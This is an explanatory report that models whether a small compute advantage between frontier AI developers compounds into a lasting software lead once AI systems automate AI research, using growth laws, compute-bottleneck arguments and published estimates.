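# Whether small compute leads compound once AI systems automate AI research

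## What a compute lead is and how it could compound

A compute lead is an advantage in computing power that one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) holds over another. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train and run their AI systems on very large numbers of specialized chips, and some have more chips than others. Until recently, having more chips let a developer build larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, a developer could also use its chips to run more of these systems as researchers, and their discoveries would let it get more work out of the same chips. Some researchers and executives think a lead could compound in this way until nobody could catch up, while others expect leads among the top developers to stay small.

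### Compute and what developers do with it

A developer's *compute* is the stock of chips it can use, whether owned or rented, measured by how many calculations they can perform in a given time. Because chips differ in speed, the research organization Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI.

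The *compute ratio*, c, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. It is about 1.1 for OpenAI over DeepMind, 1.2 for Anthropic over Meta and 2.8 for OpenAI over SpaceXAI. OpenAI may not actually lead DeepMind, since the plausible range for DeepMind's compute runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Only part of a developer's compute goes to research. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the other half to serve customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one half as a simplified figure for the whole industry in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the share cannot reach 100 percent because a company with no revenue could not raise the money for next year's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development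 compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other exploratory work. A developer's *research compute* is the part of its compute that runs experiments and the AI systems that do research.

Suppose two laboratories are alike in staff, methods and software, but one has 1.2 million H100-equivalents and the other has 1 million, a compute ratio of 1.2. If each uses half its chips for research, the leader has 600,000 for research and the follower has 500,000. The example holds both shares at half because the follower could otherwise close the gap by raising its research share to 60 percent, at some cost in revenue.

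### From hiring researchers to running them

The *automation threshold* is the point at which AI systems can do essentially all the research that improves AI. Below it, a developer has to hire its researchers, so extra chips do not add any. The two laboratories have the same staff, but the leader's researchers have more compute for experiments.

Above the threshold, a developer can add researchers by running more copies of an *automated AI researcher*, an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher without help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that many copies could work in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there is compute for them. Suppose that each automated researcher needs ten chips, an arbitrary figure, and that each laboratory splits its research compute equally between researchers and experiments. The leader can then run 30,000 researchers and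 the follower 25,000.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a function of two inputs, compute for experiments and cognitive labor. Cognitive labor includes both human researchers and the AI systems that a developer's chips can run. The function has constant returns to scale, so 20 percent more of both inputs yields 20 percent more effort. Below the threshold, a leader with 20 percent more compute has 20 percent more of only one input, so its effort exceeds the follower's by less than 20 percent. Well above the threshold, where human labor hardly counts, it has 20 percent more of both. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes full automation as a world in which the pace of progress is "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or else by how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods.

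The threshold is an idealization, and writers draw it in different places. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, a standard the leading companies already meet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set a stricter threshold, at which AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. They note that companies might still employ people even then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had been much faster since about that summer, mainly because of AI's growing part in building its successors.

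### Lag and gap

People commonly measure a leader's advantage in two ways. The *time lag* is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same date. The two are easy to confuse, but one can grow without the other growing.

According to Anthropic's figures, the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Suppose a follower is exactly four months behind a leader whose systems handle 12-hour tasks when the trend speeds up. On the old trend, the follower's systems handle about 8-hour tasks, so the gap in task length is a factor of 1.5. Four months later, the leader has reached 24 hours and the follower 12. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap in task length has grown to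 a factor of 2. At one doubling a month, the same lag would be a factor of 16.

A compute ratio converts into a lag in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If both laboratories in the example grew at that rate, the follower would need about seven weeks to reach the leader's current number of chips. A seven-week lead is small unless something magnifies it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long agreements to restrain AI development could hold, uses the same conversion when it equates half of the leader's compute with what the leader had six months earlier.

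### What "compound" can mean

Software could magnify this lead. A developer's *software level*, A, is how much useful cognitive work its AI does with a fixed amount of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines effective compute as A multiplied by the number of chips. The two laboratories begin with the same software, so the leader's advantage in effective compute is 20 percent, the same as its advantage in chips. If the leader's software became 1.5 times as good as the follower's, the advantage would grow to 80 percent.

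In the strongest sense, a lead compounds if the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's grows without limit for as long as research continues, for example from 1.1 to 1.5 to 10. The ratio might instead grow and then level off, so that the leader's software stays, say, 1.4 times as good. If the ratio levels off at a high enough value, the lead could matter as much in practice as one that grows without limit.

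The follower's lag in months could also grow while the leader's relative advantage stays the same. Suppose the leader's software is always 1.2 times as good as the follower's. While software doubles in quality every six months, the follower is less than two months behind. If progress slows to one doubling every three years, the follower is more than nine months behind, even though the leader's AI is no further ahead in what it can do.

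An "intelligence explosion" differs from all of these because the term usually describes the path of AI progress as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as the state in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Two laboratories could both reach this state with the follower still passing every milestone exactly seven weeks after the leader, although their capability gap would widen for the reason just given.

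### The argument for compounding

A short calculation shows how the strong version is supposed to work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a rule under which quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so a leader with 20 percent more compute does research about 9.5 percent faster. If the follower doubles its software level every year, the leader multiplies its own by 2.14 in the first year and ends that year with software 7 percent better than the follower's. Better software gets more out of every chip, so the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 20 percent to 28. The leader's research then speeds up further, and its advantage reaches about 41 percent after two years and 60 after three.

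The sum is a generous one. Nothing leaks to the follower, the leader keeps its edge in chips, and, though it is further along, it finds the next idea no harder to come by than the follower does. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Extra compute speeds up research.
2. The speed-up feeds back: better AI makes for faster research, and strongly enough to widen the gap.
3. The gains stay private, so that rivals cannot copy them in time.
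4. The lead in compute lasts or grows.
5. The resulting gap becomes decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals if it chose to.

People close to the industry often make versions of this argument. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) notes that frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than their competitors can. Developers with many chips could then pull further ahead of those with few, without any change in the ratio of their compute. Epoch AI called this a wildcard. It judged that the gains so far were perhaps noticeable and that bigger ones were likely within a few years.

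The best-known statement of this idea is in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), which defended American limits on chip sales to China. Because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he said it was unclear whether such a lead would last. Anthropic went further in its pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

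Amadori and colleagues also describe, but do not argue for, a doctrine that takes this reasoning furthest. Under this doctrine, once AI does the research, any gap "could only grow over time", and even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable.

These claims are mostly about differences larger than 20 percent. Epoch AI was writing about companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute. Amodei was comparing a country with millions of advanced chips to one that could not get them. The doctrine covers small leads, but in capability rather than compute, among developers who cross the threshold at different times. These claims leave open whether a compute ratio of 1.2 is enough to start the process, which is harder to argue.

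### The case that leads stay small

Skeptics can dispute nearly every premise of the argument, including the assumption that a leading developer can keep getting more chips. All the leading developers draw on one world supply, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. For a few years, then, a successful company can grow its compute faster than the industry by taking a bigger share. After that, its growth depends on how many chips the world makes, however capable its AI is. This limits how far a compute lead can grow but doesn't close it, because one developer can still have 1.2 times as much compute as another when both reach the limit.

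Research itself has diminishing returns. In the conversation with Patel, Amodei described the returns to research compute as logarithmic, so each further step of progress takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. A company that raised the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 70 percent would get only a slightly better model. Ideas also become harder to find, and the leader meets the hard problems first, which hold it back before they affect the follower. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster research was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it appeared to be strengthening. Experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

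Copying could also help a follower catch up. If most research compute goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result with a fraction of the compute, as Epoch AI has noted. A competitor can also train its models on the outputs of the leader's. Epoch AI guesses that this saves several-fold in compute, which it thinks is too little to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. But the follower in the running example is short by only a sixth, so even a modest amount of copying might be enough. Recursive improvement could even help the follower. If the leader uses one model to build a second and the second to build a third, a rival that gets hold of the third has skipped the work of building the first two. The leader's obvious response is to keep its best models to itself.

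Amodei told Patel that he did not expect AI to become a monopoly. He expected "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive. But he allowed that AI systems able to build other AI systems might spread that ability through the whole economy and leave nobody with a lasting advantage. This conflicts less with his 2025 essay than it might seem, because the essay was about a rival without the chips to compete, while the interview was about a handful of companies that all have them.

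## How extra compute speeds up automated research

Hardly anyone doubts the first premise, that extra compute speeds up research. People disagree about how much it helps and what changes when AI systems replace human staff. Chips run both the AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas, so the gain from better AI depends on how well researchers can compensate for a shortage of experiments.

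### From chips to researchers and experiments

The running example assumed that each automated researcher needs ten chips. We can roughly estimate such a figure from the arithmetic that a language model does. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. A model that uses 500 billion parameters therefore needs about a trillion operations per token. An H100 chip can do nearly a quadrillion operations a second. If it achieves a tenth of that when generating text, it produces about 100 tokens a second, which is enough to run two researchers that each think and write at 50 tokens a second.

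On these assumptions, the follower could run 500,000 automated researchers on the 250,000 chips it sets aside for them, and the leader could run 600,000. But AI systems often do better on hard problems when they make many attempts and keep the best one. If it takes 20 parallel attempts to match one human researcher, each automated researcher needs ten chips, and the follower can run only 25,000 and the leader 30,000. Automated researchers can work all 168 hours of the week, so 25,000 of them put in as many hours as 105,000 people on a 40-hour week. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but the leader would still have 1.2 times as many researchers as the follower, because each assumption applies equally to both.

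Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. If the laboratory halves the computation per token, it can run twice as many. Economic models therefore represent the labor of AI researchers as the software level multiplied by compute, A × C.

The other half of each laboratory's research compute goes to experiments. If an experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a day, the follower completes 250 a day and the leader 300. But methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so a laboratory may learn most from experiments close in size to the models it plans to build. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of a laboratory's total compute, which is 10,000 chips for the follower and 12,000 for the leader. Each can then run 25 experiments at a time, so the leader runs larger experiments but no more of them. It could run 30 experiments of the follower's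 size, but it would then learn less about the larger model it has the chips to train.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Developers disclose little about how they divide their compute. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and seems to take a larger share of Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of this is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

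AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budgets on finding out what works, rather than on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took about a tenth of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either Chinese developer, so the pattern does not seem to depend on size.

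These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the $3 billion labeled "training" to an estimated $2 billion labeled "research" to reach its total of $5 billion for 2024.

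At present, running AI researchers probably takes much less compute than experiments do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research and development made up about 12 percent of research compute in one week of July. If running AI researchers took a similar share, the even split in the running example describes a laboratory much further along in automation than Anthropic was then.

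### The research production function

A production function is an equation that relates inputs to output. The models in this literature use variants of the following one:

pace of software progress = constant × A^φ × F(L, K)^λ

The function F combines cognitive labor, L, and compute for experiments, K, into research effort. The term A^φ describes whether ideas become easier or harder to find as software, A, improves. Once AI systems do all the research, L is proportional to A × C, where C is the amount of compute, and K is proportional to C. More chips therefore increase both labor and experiment compute, while better software increases only labor.

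Doubling a laboratory's chips doubles both L and K, and so doubles research effort. The pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is less than double if λ is below 1. λ may be below 1 because research is hard to divide among more and more workers. Two teams may test the same idea. Some work also has to happen in order. If ten experiments take a week each and each depends on the previous result, they take ten weeks however many researchers the laboratory has.

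If λ is 1, a leader with 20 percent more chips does research 20 percent faster. The speedup falls to 9.5 percent, the figure used earlier, if λ is 0.5, and to 5.6 percent if λ is 0.3.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both set λ to one half, a common choice. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that devotes half its compute to research gets through this period in 18 months, while one that devotes a quarter takes 22. The delay is short partly because of λ and partly because the model's compute doubles every six months, so the slower laboratory has more chips when it reaches the later stages. By the same formula, a laboratory with a sixth less compute than the first would take about 19 months. Gan assumed this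 value of λ rather than estimating it from data.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different formula that gives compute more weight. Following a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, it takes progress to be proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In a fully automated laboratory, compute also supplies the labor, and the exponents add up to 1, so 20 percent more chips would make research 20 percent faster. A laboratory with a fixed human staff would gain only 8.6 percent, so automation would more than double the leader's benefit from its extra chips.

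That probably overstates the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration of labor as employees doing four hours of work in every hour. Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many colleagues, because it also shortens steps that must be done in sequence. If the formula uses labor in this sense, extra copies of an AI researcher would speed up research less than the exponent of 0.55 implies.

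At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labor out of its equation for progress, which depends on the existing level of software and on experiment compute raised to the power λ. The paper justifies this on the grounds that compute may be the main bottleneck and that leaving labor out keeps the mathematics simple. In this model, replacing human researchers with AI ones would not change the value of extra chips.

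### The compute bottleneck

Extra chips can increase researchers and experiments together, but better software mainly increases the number of researchers. If software improves a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, a laboratory could have a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same experiment compute. Whether research keeps speeding up then depends on the function F. Most of the debate uses a form called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

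F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of experiments. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the kind Tadepalli uses, in which each doubling of researchers raises research effort by the same percentage. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and with compute fixed, research speed has an upper limit no matter how many researchers are added.

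Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works through a case with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights. If both inputs equal 1 today, research speed is also 1. If the number of researchers then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, the labor term becomes 10 to the power −0.2, or 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives 2.8, so research becomes 2.8 times as fast. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, the labor term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5 to the power −5, so research could become at most 32 times as fast as today.

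The table applies the same calculation to other values, with compute fixed and before any allowance for λ.

| Researchers, compared with today | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI, who made this objection to a software-driven explosion, had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they cited one for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at around six times. Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between 2 and about 100 times.

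Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One of its reasons is that economists estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust both the figures from manufacturing and Forethought's own lower bound of −0.2. The economists' estimates also come from adding workers of the same kind, while automated researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

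Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible on their own terms. With unlimited expert labor, a laboratory could optimize all its software, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. After thinking through such possibilities and talking to AI researchers, Davidson concluded that a ceiling below ten is not credible. This conclusion rests on informed judgment rather than measurement, and a skeptic could still accept the lower ceiling.

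A more fundamental objection to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software then increases both AI labor and the number of experiments, so neither stays fixed and becomes a bottleneck. But this objection works only if a laboratory can keep learning from models of that ability. If it has to experiment on models nearly as large as its latest, each efficiency gain goes into making those models more capable, and the number of experiments doesn't increase.

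Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. The world can therefore run fewer experiments of nearly that size than before, yet progress has not slowed. But this evidence covers the world as a whole, and a single company could have expanded its experiments in step with its largest models. Final training runs take only a small share of spending, which shows that developers still pay for a great deal of experimenting.

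Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year. It expects bottlenecks to matter little until AI labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. Under the formula, however, they matter sooner, because with a thousand times as many researchers, research is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0.

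Experience so far is not enough to determine ρ. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the pace of research and development at Anthropic. For the same productivity gain, the formula with equal weights gives a speed-up of 1.9 if ρ is 0, 1.8 if it is −0.2 and 1.7 if it is −0.4. The ceilings for these three values range from about six to infinity, but within the range observed so far, the predicted speed-ups are too close to tell apart.

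### Evidence from four laboratories

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate substitution in AI research directly, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the compute each company used.

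The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, which corresponds to a positive ρ, and complements if it is below 1.

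Using total research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. Researchers and compute would then be strong substitutes, and limited compute would not cap progress in AI research. They then replaced total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute the company uses to train its models, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

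The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, since models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Throughout the period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute and a shrinking share to wages. If the input is raw compute, companies bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share of spending rose, as happens when compute and labor are substitutes. If the input is near-frontier experiments, companies kept paying for them as they got more expensive instead of using more staff, as happens when experiments and labor are complements. The disagreement about ρ therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

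Neither estimate is reliable. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the answer, but it changes it completely. The result for total compute also depends on the data. Using only the years from 2020 onward lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies complements, though it is close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

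The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, because the calculation depends only on changes. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong, as the paper acknowledges. The assumption also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

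Every researcher also counts equally in the data. The data cannot show what would happen if researchers became much faster or cleverer, because no company could buy that kind of labor between 2014 and 2024.

### The abacus objection

A thought experiment casts doubt on the CES formula itself. It starts from a laboratory that has the staff of a leading AI company today, but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, the formula implies that replacing the abacus with an unlimited number of modern chips would speed up the laboratory's research less than sixfold. This is absurd, because almost nothing in modern AI would be possible without the chips. Because the two inputs have equal weights, the formula also implies that a single slow researcher in charge of a vast data center would gain less than sixfold from unlimited research labor, which is just as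 absurd. If the sixfold ceiling is wrong in both cases, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a company that starts from today's mix of labor and compute.

Past growth in AI research also suggests that compute and researchers are not strong complements. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by something like eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have become the main constraint long ago. Companies should also have spent a falling share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has risen.

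Defenders of the formula can reply that equal weights make sense only where neither input is much scarcer than the other. In the abacus laboratory, one more researcher would add almost nothing and the first chip would add a great deal, so equal weights would be wrong there. Today's developers pay very high salaries for the best researchers while their staff keep asking for more compute, which suggests that more of either would be valuable. Companies may have created this balance themselves, since they choose how to divide their money between staff and chips.

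Whitfill and Wu instead keep the formula but use the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run as its input. That number has not grown by eight orders of magnitude. It may have fallen, because the largest models have grown along with the stock of chips. On this account, companies have had to buy ever more chips just to keep the number of useful experiments steady, which fits their rising spending.

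The objection therefore most weakens the case for a low ceiling based on raw compute, and it pushes plausible values of ρ in that version toward zero. It is less effective against the claim that a shortage of large experiments holds research back, but even that claim has an awkward consequence. A laboratory with today's chips and a staff who all thought ten times more slowly would surely make much slower progress than today's laboratories do. A low ceiling on labor would therefore mean that speed helps a great deal up to the human level and very little beyond it.

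An asymmetric formula might describe research better than CES, one in which extra compute would always help, because a laboratory can run bigger experiments, while the gain from extra researchers would level off.

### Weaker feedback, more valuable chips

A compute bottleneck weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research, because the extra researchers have too few experiments to run, but it also makes each additional chip for experiments matter more. In Davidson's case with ρ at −0.2, doubling the initial number of researchers speeds up research by 40 percent, and adding 20 percent more experiment compute speeds it up by 9.5 percent. Once there are a thousand times as many researchers, doubling their number again adds only 14 percent, while the same 20 percent of extra compute adds nearly 16 percent.

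The ceiling also rises in proportion to experiment compute, whatever the value of ρ, so a laboratory with 20 percent more compute has a ceiling 20 percent higher. This makes it harder for a follower to compensate with better software. If ρ is zero, a follower with a sixth less compute needs software about 1.4 times as good as the leader's to match the leader's research effort. If ρ is −0.2 and researchers are already a thousand times as numerous, the follower needs software about 2.7 times as good. At the ceiling, software improvements that only add researchers would not be enough, however large they were.

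Anthropic's recent acceleration may reflect both inputs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

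Tadepalli disputes how METR divided the credit for the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of it to AI itself. The two accounts are closer than their percentages, since AI assistance may be what made the extra compute worth buying. But if Tadepalli is right, a laboratory that gained the same AI assistance but could not get more chips would have accelerated much less.

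A shortage of chips can also push researchers to economize. Epoch AI suggests that developers with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a developer with very large training runs loses more when an untested method fails. But it points out that testing whether a method works at scale often takes a lot of compute. A developer with less compute may therefore find a promising idea first and still need longer to confirm that it works in a large model.

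## When two unequal labs drift apart and when they do not

Extra chips speed up research, so a laboratory with 1.2 times its rival's compute pulls ahead at first, though its lead may not keep growing. Better software lets the leader run even more AI researchers, but the leader also uses up the easy ideas sooner than its rival does. The returns to research, r, measure the balance between these two effects, and the second premise of the argument for compounding depends largely on r.

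### Two laboratories writing papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

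If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third a little over one. All the doublings, however many there are, take no more than eight months in total. Eth and Davidson call this a *software intelligence explosion*, because progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

A second laboratory with 20 percent more chips runs 1.2 researchers for every one at the first, so it finishes each doubling in five sixths of the time. In the slow case, this leader completes three doublings in 7.9 months, while the follower needs 9.5. In the fast case, the leader completes an infinite series of doublings in 6.7 months, while the follower needs eight. The follower takes 20 percent longer in both cases, but it ends up much further behind in the fast one. It is well into its third doubling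 when the leader completes three in the slow case, but has completed only six when the leader completes infinitely many in the fast case.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. They are about 0.63 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes two months.

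### The growth law

The toy model leaves out experiments and assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much. A standard growth law allows for both:

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+m), where m = αλ − β

The left side is the pace of software progress, k is a constant, and C and λ have the same meaning as in the production function. The weight α is the share of research effort that depends on AI labor rather than experiments. (The CES formula above used the same letter for the weight of experiments, but both weights are one half in the examples here.) The last parameter, β, is how fast ideas get harder to find. Better software therefore speeds up research by adding labor, at a strength of αλ, and slows it down by using up ideas, at a strength of β. The returns to research are the ratio of the two:

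r = αλ/β

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord derives the version of this law in which α equals 1. It comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which ideas get harder to find but a growing number of researchers makes up for it. Ord writes r for the whole exponent on A, which differs from the ratio used here, though both cross 1 at the same point.

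The results below for two laboratories are this report's own calculations from the law, not published findings. Both laboratories start with the same software, and each keeps a fixed number of chips. They divide their chips the same way and learn nothing from each other. The examples set both λ and α to one half.

### The lag

Compare the two laboratories when they have the same software, rather than on the same date. Everything on the right side of the equation is then equal except C^λ, so the leader improves c^λ times as fast as the follower did at that level. With c at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, that is 1.095 times as fast. Since this is true at every level, the two go through the same history at different speeds:

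leader's software at time t = follower's software at time c^λ × t

Turning this around gives the time lag:

lag = t × (1 − 1/c^λ)

The follower trails by 8.7 percent of the time since the start, so it is about one month behind after a year and two months behind after two years. The lag is 5.3 percent if λ is 0.3 and 16.7 percent if λ is 1. These percentages don't depend on r, so the lag grows steadily whether progress is fizzling out or exploding.

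It does not depend on the form of the production function either, provided that the function has constant returns to scale. With AI labor equal to A × C and experiment compute proportional to C, constant returns let us take C outside the function:

F(A × C, C) = C × F(A, 1)

Research effort is then compute multiplied by a term that depends only on software. Two laboratories with the same software differ in research effort by a factor of c and in speed by a factor of c^λ, whatever the form of F. A severe compute bottleneck slows both laboratories at the same software levels, and the follower still trails by 8.7 percent of elapsed time.

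Other models lead to the same result. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the feedback differently from Gan but covers the same range of capability, and research at the top of that range is ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute. The pace is again a function of capability, multiplied by the square root of research compute. If compute stayed fixed, a follower in that model would also trail by 8.7 percent.

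The dispute over bottlenecks still matters for the gap, because a lag of a given length is worth more when software improves quickly.

### The gap

When r is below 1, m is negative and the growth law has the solution

A = (A₀^|m| + |m| × k × C^λ × t)^(1/|m|)

where A₀ is the starting level. As time passes, the starting level matters less and less, and the ratio of the leader's software to the follower's approaches c^(λ/|m|). Written in terms of r, the limit is

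c^(r/(α(1 − r)))

With α at one half, the exponent is 2 when r is 0.5, so the leader's software ends up 1.44 times as good as the follower's. When r is 0.9, the exponent is 18 and the ratio approaches a limit of about 27. A small difference in chips can therefore grow into a large difference in software without any explosion, but this would be extremely slow. At r = 0.9, the ratio takes about 180 times as long to reach half its limit as the follower's software takes to double for the first time. By then, the follower's software would have improved by a factor of around 10^24.

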